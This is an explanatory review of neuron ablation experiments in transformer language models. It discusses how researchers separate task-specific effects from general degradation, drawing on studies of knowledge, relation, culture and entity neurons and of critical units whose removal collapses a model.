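# Telling specific effects from general degradation when neurons in language models are ablated

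## Ablation and the problem of general damage

Ablation is a method for studying a trained neural network in which a researcher disables one or more units, runs the network again on the same inputs and measures what changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the method with brain lesion studies, which neuroscientists use to work out what particular areas of the brain do. Ablation is one of the standard ways to look for the internal parts of a language model that produce a behaviour.

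Suppose a model stops naming capital cities correctly after researchers switch off fifty of its neurons. Those neurons may handle capital cities, or switching them off may have damaged the model so badly that it fails at nearly everything. A test made up only of questions about capitals gives the same result in both cases.

### What a neuron is and what ablation removes

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next or of filling a blank. The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. For every position, the model maintains a long vector called the residual stream. Each block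 takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into token probabilities.

The neurons, or hidden units, are inside the MLP block. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, define the activation of neuron i as

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · LN(x))

where x is the residual stream at that position, LN rescales it, wᵢ is the neuron's set of input weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The activation is a single number. Each neuron also has an output vector vᵢ, which stays the same for every input once training is over. The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds all the products to the stream:

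x_new = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The input weights therefore determine when a neuron is active, and the output vector determines what it contributes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated the input weights as the keys of a memory and the output vectors as its values. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and asked annotators to examine the texts that most activated each one. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as text that ends in a range of times or text about television shows. Much of the later search for neurons that hold particular facts builds on this key-value view.

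Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation aᵢ. Setting the activation to zero removes the term aᵢvᵢ from the sum. Researchers also replace it with the neuron's average activation or its activation on a different input, and the choice can affect the result. In every case the weights stay the same, and the only direct change is to the multiple of vᵢ added to the residual stream.

The indirect changes are much wider, because every later block works on the altered stream. Even the direct effect on the output is broad. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, ignoring normalisation, adding a neuron's output aᵢvᵢ multiplies each token's unnormalised score by exp(aᵢ(e · vᵢ)), where e is the vector the model uses to score that token. Removing one neuron from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model,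 can therefore shift the odds of all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, though most shifts may be tiny.

Different behaviours also use the same neurons. In the 16-layer model from 2020, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Millière and Buckner add that individual neurons often help represent several unrelated concepts, so disabling a neuron affects more than the function a researcher meant to target. Some side effects are therefore to be expected, and the important questions are how large they are and which tasks they affect.

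### The usual experiment

Modern models have too many neurons for researchers to test each one separately on every prompt. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and roughly two to four billion parameters. Researchers therefore first give each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to a chosen output. They then ablate the neurons with the highest scores and report how far performance falls on the target task, meaning the fact, skill or behaviour they want to explain.

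Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, provided an influential version. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their score for a neuron with ordinary activation āᵢ is

Attr(i) = āᵢ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αāᵢ)/∂aᵢ] dα

Here P is the probability of the correct answer. The formula adds up the change in P as the activation rises from zero to its ordinary value, and Dai and colleagues approximate this total in 20 steps. They kept the neurons that scored high across several phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen only because they were strongly active.

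If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals the probability of the correct answer with the neuron intact minus the probability of that answer with the neuron at zero. Ranking neurons by attribution therefore ranks them by how much removing each one damages the target, so it would be surprising if ablating the top-ranked neurons did not hurt it. The score measures no other task, so a neuron that matters for almost any sentence can rank as high as one that matters only for Dublin. Requiring a high score across several phrasings does not exclude such a neuron, since it would score high on all of them. Comparing the lists for different facts would help. Dai and colleagues did this and found that facts about different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average.

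Dai and colleagues also measured damage to other relations using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct tokens. Higher perplexity is worse, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. When they erased the output vectors of 20 neurons associated with places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on prompts about places of birth and from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations. The effect was less specific for places of work, where perplexity rose by 141% on the erased relation and 10% on the others.

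Test items like these, which fall outside the target task, form an off-target set. Their off-target set was narrow because it contained only prompts about other relations, which cannot reveal damage to arithmetic, grammar or ordinary prose.

### Why a drop on the target task is ambiguous

In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 80% of questions about capital cities, the target task, and 80% of questions about chemical symbols. Researchers try two ablations, X and Y, that each remove the same number of neurons. As a control, they separately remove that number of randomly chosen neurons.

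| Invented example | Capital cities (target) | Chemical symbols (other task) |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 80% | 80% |
| Ablation X | 50% | 78% |
| Ablation Y | 50% | 52% |
| Random neurons | 79% | 79% |

Ablating either X or Y lowers the model's score on capital cities by 30 points, while ablating random neurons lowers it by one. Both effects are clearly larger than the control's, but this task alone can't distinguish X from Y. The second column shows that ablating X lowers the score on chemical symbols by only 2 points, so its effect is selective, meaning that it harms the target task much more than a comparable one. Ablating Y lowers the chemical symbols score by 28 points. This looks like general degradation, a loss of performance across unrelated tasks and ordinary text, although a researcher would want to test more than one other task before saying so with confidence.

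The random control does not catch Y because removing randomly chosen neurons usually does only mild damage. Networks tend to decline gradually as they lose arbitrary parts, a property that researchers call graceful degradation and that Millière and Buckner trace to experiments of the 1980s. Yet a few units can be vital to the whole model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes the model collapse, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same types of module does limited harm. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes similarly critical neurons, and finds that masking as many as 1,000 random units in a neighbouring part of the MLP block causes no collapse. Ablating such critical neurons would do more harm than ablating random ones on any target task. Random controls vary in strictness, but all of them compare one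 set of units with another on the same task, so none can replace the second column.

Published experiments have run into this problem. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing hidden states linked to grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test by practically the same amount as removing random hidden states, and attributed the drop to general degradation. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that removing a core set of parameters made the model worse at predicting human brain activity, but also raised its perplexity to extreme levels. The study notes that the model may predict brain activity less well partly because it no longer works properly, and recommends comparison with other lesions that do equal harm to language modelling overall.

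*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invented example, using attention heads, the units of the attention block. Huang selected the five heads of GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a task of copying word sequences. On new examples, removing them lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the selected five. But removing the selected heads also lowered the log probability on arithmetic by about 0.27, only 0.139 less than on copying. Random sets of heads produced a difference that large often enough (p = 0.078) that Huang called the result only suggestive, and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The GPT-2 results are therefore strong evidence that the selected heads matter more to copying than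 random heads do, but weak evidence that their effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads did pass the test against arithmetic.

Huang's experiment also shows how the second column can mislead. GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly before ablation, so its accuracy could not fall, and an ablation that severely damaged the model would have seemed to leave arithmetic unaffected. Huang avoided this by measuring log probability, which can still fall when accuracy is zero.

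### Importance, selectivity and storage

Reports of ablation experiments often fail to distinguish between three claims. The weakest is that the units are important, meaning that the model does worse on the target task without them. The relevant comparison is between ablating the chosen units and ablating the same number of random units of the same type. Li and Subramani use such a control because removing any set of units takes away some of the network's capacity. If removing the chosen units does clearly more damage, that establishes their importance, but the lack of a clear difference does not rule it out. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that later components often adjust when an earlier one is gone, so the behaviour partly survives and the measured drop understates what the missing component did.

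Selectivity is the claim that the units matter more for this task than for others. As Li and Subramani observe, a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. Testing selectivity therefore requires measuring performance on other tasks of similar difficulty under the same ablation. Researchers can also ablate the units selected for those other tasks and see whether the pattern reverses. A single comparison task provides only weak evidence. Ablation X might have disabled something the model uses to answer questions about capitals but not chemical symbols, such as its handling of country names. It would then also impair the model's answers about currencies or flags.

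Neither comparison establishes the strongest claim, that the units store the fact or carry out the skill. The clearest demonstration comes from a microprocessor, a machine whose workings engineers know completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. Those are perfectly selective by the standard of the invented example, yet none of them contains any part of *Donkey Kong*. They implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that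 only one of the three games happened to depend on.

A similar worry applies to the attribution score. *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the score conflates influence with storage, because a neuron can have a large effect on the model's output without storing the information that the output expresses.

To show that units store information, researchers need evidence of what the units contribute, as well as what fails without them. One option is activation patching, in which researchers copy a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying it from a prompt about France into a prompt about Germany changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, the unit carries information about which capital to name. But the unit may only be passing on that information from an earlier layer. Huang treats explaining what the units compute as a separate step, beyond showing an intervention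 effect and a specific causal contribution, and does not claim to have reached it.

Researchers draw three conclusions from ablation experiments on neurons. One view, which began with Dai and colleagues, is that some neurons serve particular facts or skills and that well-chosen ablations find them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view. Another is that ablations often hit neurons that the whole model relies on, so the failure on the target task is one symptom of general damage. A third view, represented by *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), is that even selective damage does not show that the ablated neurons store the knowledge or skill that is lost.

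## The case that some neurons serve particular facts or skills

In its strongest form, this view is that for some facts, relations and skills, a model depends on a small set of neurons far more heavily than it does for comparable tasks, and that researchers can find that set by a repeatable procedure. A neuron in the set can also contribute to other tasks, and it need not store a fact on its own.

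If some neurons serve a particular fact or skill, disabling them should hurt the target task much more than disabling other neurons would, and should do little harm elsewhere. Strengthening them should improve performance on the target task. In the intact model, they should be active mainly on relevant text. The case depends on finding all of these results together, because general degradation can explain a failure on the target task but cannot easily explain the whole set.

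### How Dai and colleagues chose the neurons

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their dataset contained 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine phrasings per relation. To approximate the integral in a neuron's attribution score, they set the neuron to 5% of its ordinary activation and measured how steeply the probability of the correct answer changed with the activation. They repeated this at 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%, averaged the 20 slopes, and multiplied the result by the ordinary activation. Measuring the slope only at the ordinary activation could miss an important neuron, because the probability may have levelled off at that point.

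Dai and colleagues then kept every neuron whose score was more than a fifth of the highest score on that prompt. They expected this first list to include false positives, such as neurons that respond to a prompt's grammar or wording. They reasoned that the false positives would change from one phrasing to the next, while the neurons for the fact would stay the same. They therefore kept only neurons that made the list for more than a set share of a fact's phrasings, starting at 70% and adjusting this cutoff for each relation in steps of five percentage points until facts had two to five neurons on average.

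The procedure aimed for a number in that range, so the average of about four neurons per fact doesn't show how many BERT needs. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts from different relations. For comparison, Dai and colleagues used activation to select sets of about the same size, which shared 2.85 neurons within a relation and 1.92 across relations. Attribution therefore picked out more distinctive neurons than activation did, although some of the neurons it assigned to a single fact seem to belong to the whole relation.

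### Weakening, strengthening and observing the neurons

Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doubling the activations of the activation-selected neurons lowered it by 1.27%. The increase adds to the evidence from ablation because the attribution score covers only activations between zero and the ordinary value. But it is only partly independent evidence, since a neuron that raises the probability of the correct answer within that range will often keep doing so just beyond it.

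Dai and colleagues also examined which texts activated the neurons without any intervention. They collected web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact, and hid the answer. As controls, they used texts that mentioned the subject, with random words hidden, and randomly sampled texts. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the first group, 0.019 on the second and −0.018 on the third. The activation-selected neurons were almost equally active on all three, at 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

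General damage cannot account for this pattern, because the researchers damaged nothing. But the neurons might respond to a kind of answer rather than a particular fact. The hidden words in the first group were answers such as cities and continents, while those in the second were arbitrary, so a neuron that responds to any blank calling for a city would show a similar difference. Dai and colleagues' examples count somewhat against this. The neurons for Dublin being Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital (averaging 6.36 for the top sentence) and much less active on a sentence that recommended Dublin as a destination (1.27), even though both blanks called for the same city. These are a few illustrative sentences, however, not a test across the dataset.

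### Updating a fact

Dai and colleagues next tried to replace facts. For each relation, they sampled ten facts that BERT knew and chose a false answer of the same type for each, such as a different city. They used only knowledge neurons that fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts shared, and changed each neuron's output vector as follows:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − e(old answer) + 8e(new answer)

Here e is the model's vector for an answer's token. After the edit, whenever the neuron is active, it pushes the model away from the old answer and strongly towards the new one.

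The edit changed BERT's prediction in 48.5% of cases and made the new answer its top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed 4.7% of predictions and never made the new answer the top prediction. The random edits still raised perplexity, by 10.1 on the same relation and by 4.3 on others. Adding a large multiple of the new answer to arbitrary neurons therefore disturbs the model without updating the fact.

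Editing random neurons is a useful but weak control, because many of them will be inactive on the prompt, and changing an inactive neuron's output vector does almost nothing. To show that knowledge neurons are special, researchers would also need to edit other neurons that are just as active on the same prompt.

### Erasing a relation

The erasing experiment comes closest to a test of selectivity. It covered four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, Dai and colleagues erased the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts.

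Perplexity is hard to compare across relations whose starting perplexities differ widely. Its natural logarithm, measured in nats, is easier to interpret. A rise of 0.69 nats means that the typical probability of the correct answer (its geometric mean) has halved. The values below are converted from Dai and colleagues' figures.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Rise in nats | Perplexity on other relations | Rise in nats |
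|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 0.73 | 120.3 → 121.6 | 0.01 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 0.31 | 143.6 → 149.5 | 0.04 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 0.83 | 120.1 → 125.3 | 0.04 |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 | 0.88 | 138.0 → 151.9 | 0.10 |

In all four cases, erasing a relation damaged it far more than it damaged the others on average. This is evidence of selectivity, but the degree varies widely. Erasing place of birth did about 68 times as much damage to that relation as to the others. The ratio was about 19 for occupation, 9 for place of work and 8 for citizenship. Erasing place of work cut the probability of the typical correct answer by 59% on that relation and by 9% on other relations.

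The ranking also depends on the measure. Subtracting the damage to other relations, instead of dividing by it, puts place of work and occupation both at about 0.78 nats, ahead of place of birth at 0.71. Raw perplexity is the most misleading measure. It rose by 1,546 points for place of birth and only 82 for place of work, although log probability fell more for place of work.

How well BERT knew each relation before the erasure also matters. It typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450, and the correct occupation about 1 in 2,279. It may have done much better on some individual facts, but overall it had little knowledge of these relations to erase. The highest ratio in the table comes from one of these two relations, and the two lowest come from citizenship and place of work, which BERT knew much better. Four relations are too few to establish a pattern.

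### What the controls leave open

Dai and colleagues used sensible controls, but no single experiment had all of them.

| Experiment | Other neurons compared | Other facts tested | Ordinary text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing or doubling a fact's neurons | Activation-selected | None | None |
| Updating a fact | Random | Same relation and other relations | None |
| Erasing a relation | None | Other relations, averaged | None |

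Without results on other facts, the zeroing experiment shows that the neurons matter for the fact being tested, but not whether zeroing them spares other facts. The low overlap between the lists makes widespread damage less likely but does not rule it out, because a neuron makes a fact's list only if it scores above a cutoff on most phrasings. A neuron can miss the lists for hundreds of facts and still contribute a little to each. Damage to other facts of the same relation is more likely, since those facts share more than one neuron on average.

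The erasing experiment lacks a comparison with other sets of 20 neurons. Erasing random sets would show how much perplexity rises when BERT loses any 20 neurons. That rise is unlikely to come close to the doubling seen for place of birth, so the omission probably does not invalidate the result. A stricter test would be to erase the occupation neurons and measure place of birth, then do the reverse. The published averages are not detailed enough for this comparison. If all 33 other relations count equally, an average rise of 0.10 nats could mean slight damage to each of them, or it could mean that four closely related ones rose by about 0.8 nats each, nearly as much as the erased relation, while the other 29 did not change.

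These experiments also could not reveal damage to grammar or ordinary prose. Later re-examinations dispute what these neurons do, and *Darkness Visible* reports that zeroing neurons chosen by this method made the correct answer more probable on 17 of 20 prompts. However, the broader view that some neurons serve particular facts or skills does not depend on BERT or on this selection method, and several newer studies fill some of the gaps in the evidence.

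### Relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that serve a whole relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, whichever company the question names. They studied 12 relations in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They define neurons more broadly than the rest of this report does, counting each column of all three weight matrices in an MLP block, and so include some of the block's outputs as well as its hidden units. By this count, the smaller model has 835,584 neurons.

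Attribution picks neurons partly by how much their removal would hurt the target. Liu and colleagues avoided this weakness by using only the neurons' ordinary outputs. They collected prompts about a relation that the model answered correctly, together with four times as many prompts about other relations. They then scored each neuron by how well high average outputs separated the two groups. The 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation, about 0.36% of the smaller model's total, became its relation-specific neurons. This procedure does not guarantee that the model will fail without them.

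To test these sets, Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons' outputs and queried the model on 50 new facts per relation, with subjects that had not appeared during selection. Accuracy fell notably on most relations. In the 13B model, it fell to zero on questions about which country a landmark is in. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws. Because the subjects were new, the results show that the neurons do more than recognise particular people or companies. But the same answers can recur across facts. Many landmarks are in the same few countries, so some of the neurons may help to produce country names.

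Liu and colleagues also provided the comparison that the erasing experiment lacked. They zeroed each relation's neurons in turn, tested all 12 relations, and calculated the proportional loss for every pair:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The off-target damage varied between relations, which an average over them would have hidden. In both models, removing the neurons for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the position they play, but not the other way round. Removing the neurons for fathers hurt answers about mothers, which is unsurprising because the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in the 7B model. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation also reduced accuracy on the continents of landmarks in both models, which was harder to anticipate. In the 13B model, removing the neurons for a landmark's country affected several other relations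 that involve location.

In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers improved when Liu and colleagues removed the neurons of any one of five other relations. They suggest that some neurons interfere with relations they do not serve. That may be right, but in a set of 50 facts, one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points, so small gains and losses could easily be noise. The patterns also differed between the two models, which makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing one relation's neurons on another relation.

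An ablation's selectivity also depended on its size. Liu and colleagues tried sets of 10 to 50,000 neurons. In the 7B model, removing just 50 reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after they removed 50,000. Average accuracy on other relations stayed roughly stable until the sets reached 3,000 or 10,000 neurons, and then declined. Even at 50,000, accuracy on other relations rarely fell close to zero. The exception was the set for company headquarters, where removing 50,000 neurons brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that this set included neurons the model needs to generate text at all.

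Liu and colleagues also examined 103 facts, across the 12 relations, that the 7B model still got right after losing 1,000 neurons but not after losing 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on just 25 of these facts. Most of the failures therefore depended on losing both groups of neurons, which they take as evidence that relational knowledge is spread over many neurons with a cumulative effect. Gradual general damage would also accumulate in this way, so the result supports their interpretation only in combination with the random control and the milder effects on other relations.

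The study supports the view better than the BERT experiments do, but only in a weaker form. It gives evidence that populations of thousands of neurons matter more to one relation than to most others, not that each fact depends on a handful of neurons. Liu and colleagues did not test ordinary text either.

### Culture neurons

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied the same approach to broader bodies of knowledge. They looked for neurons associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian culture in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using idioms, survey responses, literature and other cultural material.

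For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero on text from each culture, and rescaled the six frequencies to sum to one. They then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σₘ pₘ log pₘ

where pₘ is the neuron's share for culture m. A neuron that is equally active on all six cultures has the maximum entropy, log 6 or about 1.79. One that is active on a single culture has an entropy of zero. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values, which came to 4,588 in Llama 3.1 and 7,373 in Gemma 3.

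A neuron selected in this way might simply respond to Danish words. Namazifard and Galke therefore ran the same procedure on Wikipedia articles in each language and removed any culture neuron that also appeared on the resulting list of language neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they called these pure culture neurons.

Namazifard and Galke zeroed the neurons for each of six cultures in turn and measured perplexity on separate text from all six. Perplexity rose most on text from the culture whose neurons they had removed. Removing only the pure culture neurons produced about 76.3% of the full effect. They describe the effects on other cultures as consistently minimal, and the effects of removing equal numbers of random neurons as negligible. They found the same pattern in all four models, with minor variation.

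The grid tests selectivity between cultures well, and its test material is much closer to ordinary text than fill-in-the-blank facts are. But it does not fully separate culture from language, since the German survey items, for example, are in German. The subtraction also relies on a cutoff, so a neuron that falls just outside the 1% for German still counts as purely cultural.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, removed much of this problem by asking every question in English. The models answered multiple-choice questions about images, such as a photograph of an Indian sweet, from 25 cultural groups. The researchers used about half the questions to select neurons and the other half to test them. They compared several selection methods, each choosing 1% of the MLP neurons. One was a version of the entropy method. Another, called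 ConAct, scores a neuron by how much more often it is active on questions about its top culture than on questions about the runner-up.

| Model and method | Accuracy change on own culture | On other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea, ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA, ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.19 |
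| LLaVA, entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | −0.50 |

The changes are in percentage points. With ConAct, Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea show a moderate loss on the neurons' own culture and a loss of less than one point elsewhere, as the view predicts. The difference is much smaller in LLaVA.

The last row is a real example of the pattern shown by the invented ablation Y. Removing the entropy-selected neurons from LLaVA did almost nine times as much damage as removing random neurons, but it hurt performance on other cultures just as much.

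That result also suggests a possible explanation for the cleaner pattern in the grid from Namazifard and Galke, who relied on entropy. Their neurons may have partly tracked language, which could not help distinguish cultures in an all-English test. The two studies also differ in their models, data and measures, so the comparison does not settle whether this explanation is correct.

Neither study shows whether culture neurons matter more for culture than for language use in general. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on neurons that serve cultural knowledge across countries. Suppressing them consistently and significantly reduced scores on cultural benchmarks and had a smaller effect on tests of general language understanding. Scores also fell on kinds of cultural knowledge that were not used to select the neurons. The random control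 was an average of ten draws. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* extends the comparison to a wide range of tasks.

### Single neurons for people and places

The boldest recent evidence returns to individual neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris, whatever the question about it. They gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and compared every neuron's activation at the end of the name with its usual range on generic text. Their score was

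S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the standardised activation. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly and consistently active across prompts about the entity. As with relation-specific neurons, the damage caused by removing it plays no part in the selection.

Yona and colleagues chose the top neuron for each of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, then scaled its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. When they scaled the Obama neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed automated checks that the loss was substantial and specific to the entity, and that the model had not collapsed.

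They also tested the reverse by replacing the entity's name in a question with the letter X, giving the model an average entity representation at that position, and activating a single neuron. When they activated the matching neuron, the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer with the name present. The figure was 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron, the same as when they activated none. This is a stronger control than random neurons because the other entity's neuron came from the same selection procedure. General damage does not explain why the model recovered a specific correct answer.

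The ablation evidence is less straightforward because multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 removes its usual contribution and also adds three times the opposite contribution, which the model may never encounter in normal use. The resulting failure shows that the neuron can disrupt recall of the entity, but not how much recall depends on the neuron at its ordinary activation. In the test with the letter X, Yona and colleagues also chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

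Some of the neurons listed by Yona and colleagues may respond to a shared word rather than an entity, because the method reads the activation at the end of the name. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. But the researchers also found the same neuron for Paris in several scripts, and for the FBI under both its acronym and its full name, which spelling and wording alone cannot explain.

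The results also vary by model. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, 190 of the top 200 neurons were the same, and 123 passed the suppression test. Outside the Qwen family, only 33 to 40 neurons per model passed. In OLMo-7B, 23 of the 37 that passed also passed the activation test, but only 5 of 40 did in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Even in OLMo, which had the best results of these models, suppressing the target entity's neuron also reduced recall of the control entity.

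## The case that ablation often hits general-purpose neurons

Removing a target's neurons sometimes harms other abilities too, as it did with the entity neurons in OLMo-7B. An extreme example is removing the rare units that almost all of a language model's output depends on. As with the hypothetical ablation Y, this can look like the loss of a single ability, even when removing random neurons as a control does no harm.

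### Critical neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports a search for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model. The researchers gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, and measured how much each unit's activation changed on average over 100 noisy versions. They ranked the units by this average and zeroed them, starting with the highest, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

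Across 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for six of the models.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
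| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The study's abstract gives a perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72B model, but that figure is for Gemma-7B. The 72B model's perplexity rose by a little over three orders of magnitude, which is still a collapse. A model that assigned equal probability to every token would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama 3. Both Llama models in the table had much higher perplexity than that.

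The researchers also tested three of the largest models on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, science, coding and maths, and all three scored zero on every benchmark. Guessing would earn more than zero on the multiple-choice tests, so the models must have stopped producing usable answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for instance, answered simple factual questions with strings of backslashes. The scores therefore don't measure how much the damaged models still encoded about any subject.

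A researcher could easily misread such a collapse. In the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three critical units. With two removed, the model still ranked Paris first as the capital of France, with a probability of 46%. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.0005% and Paris dropped to 30,698th place. Someone who tested only this question might conclude that the third unit stores the capital of France.

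The units also matter as a group. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing any one of the four raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million, so a researcher who tested units one at a time would miss them.

As controls, the researchers removed up to 1,000 units from three models of about 70 billion parameters, choosing them at random, by activation or by gradient. Removing these units did far less damage than removing the critical ones. But in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, random removal was not always mild. Across 100 random draws of 1,000 units from one of the matrices that compute the hidden activations, perplexity averaged 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4, so some draws must have done much more harm than others.

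Most of the critical units are in the down-projection, the matrix that converts hidden activations into the MLP block's output. They appear to be entries of that output, each combining contributions from thousands of hidden neurons. The study therefore shows how few numbers a model can depend on, but it is only indirect evidence about the effects of ablating hidden neurons.

### Keystone neurons

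*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* defines neurons more broadly, as individual rows or columns of the weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks. The researchers gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a coding task and an arithmetic problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the model's response and listed the most active neurons in each matrix. Neurons listed for all four prompts became candidates. The researchers ranked these by activation and zeroed increasing numbers of them to see when the model collapsed.

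They applied the method to 19 models. The resulting sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and all but one contained less than 0.2% of the model's neurons. Different prompts of the same four kinds produced largely the same sets. The table shows results for two models. MGSM is a multilingual arithmetic test, and C4 is a collection of web text.

| Neurons removed | MMLU (general knowledge) | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus (coding) | C4 perplexity |
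|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: none | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.78 |
| 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.83 |
| Qwen3-8B: none | 82.1% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 15.74 |
| 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.53 |
| 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 65.1% | 17.15 |

Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero but raised perplexity by only 24%. A researcher who checked for general damage with perplexity alone could have thought the damage was small. One likely reason for the difference is that perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token after correct text, whereas a benchmark answer requires the model to build on its own output, so early errors lead to later ones.

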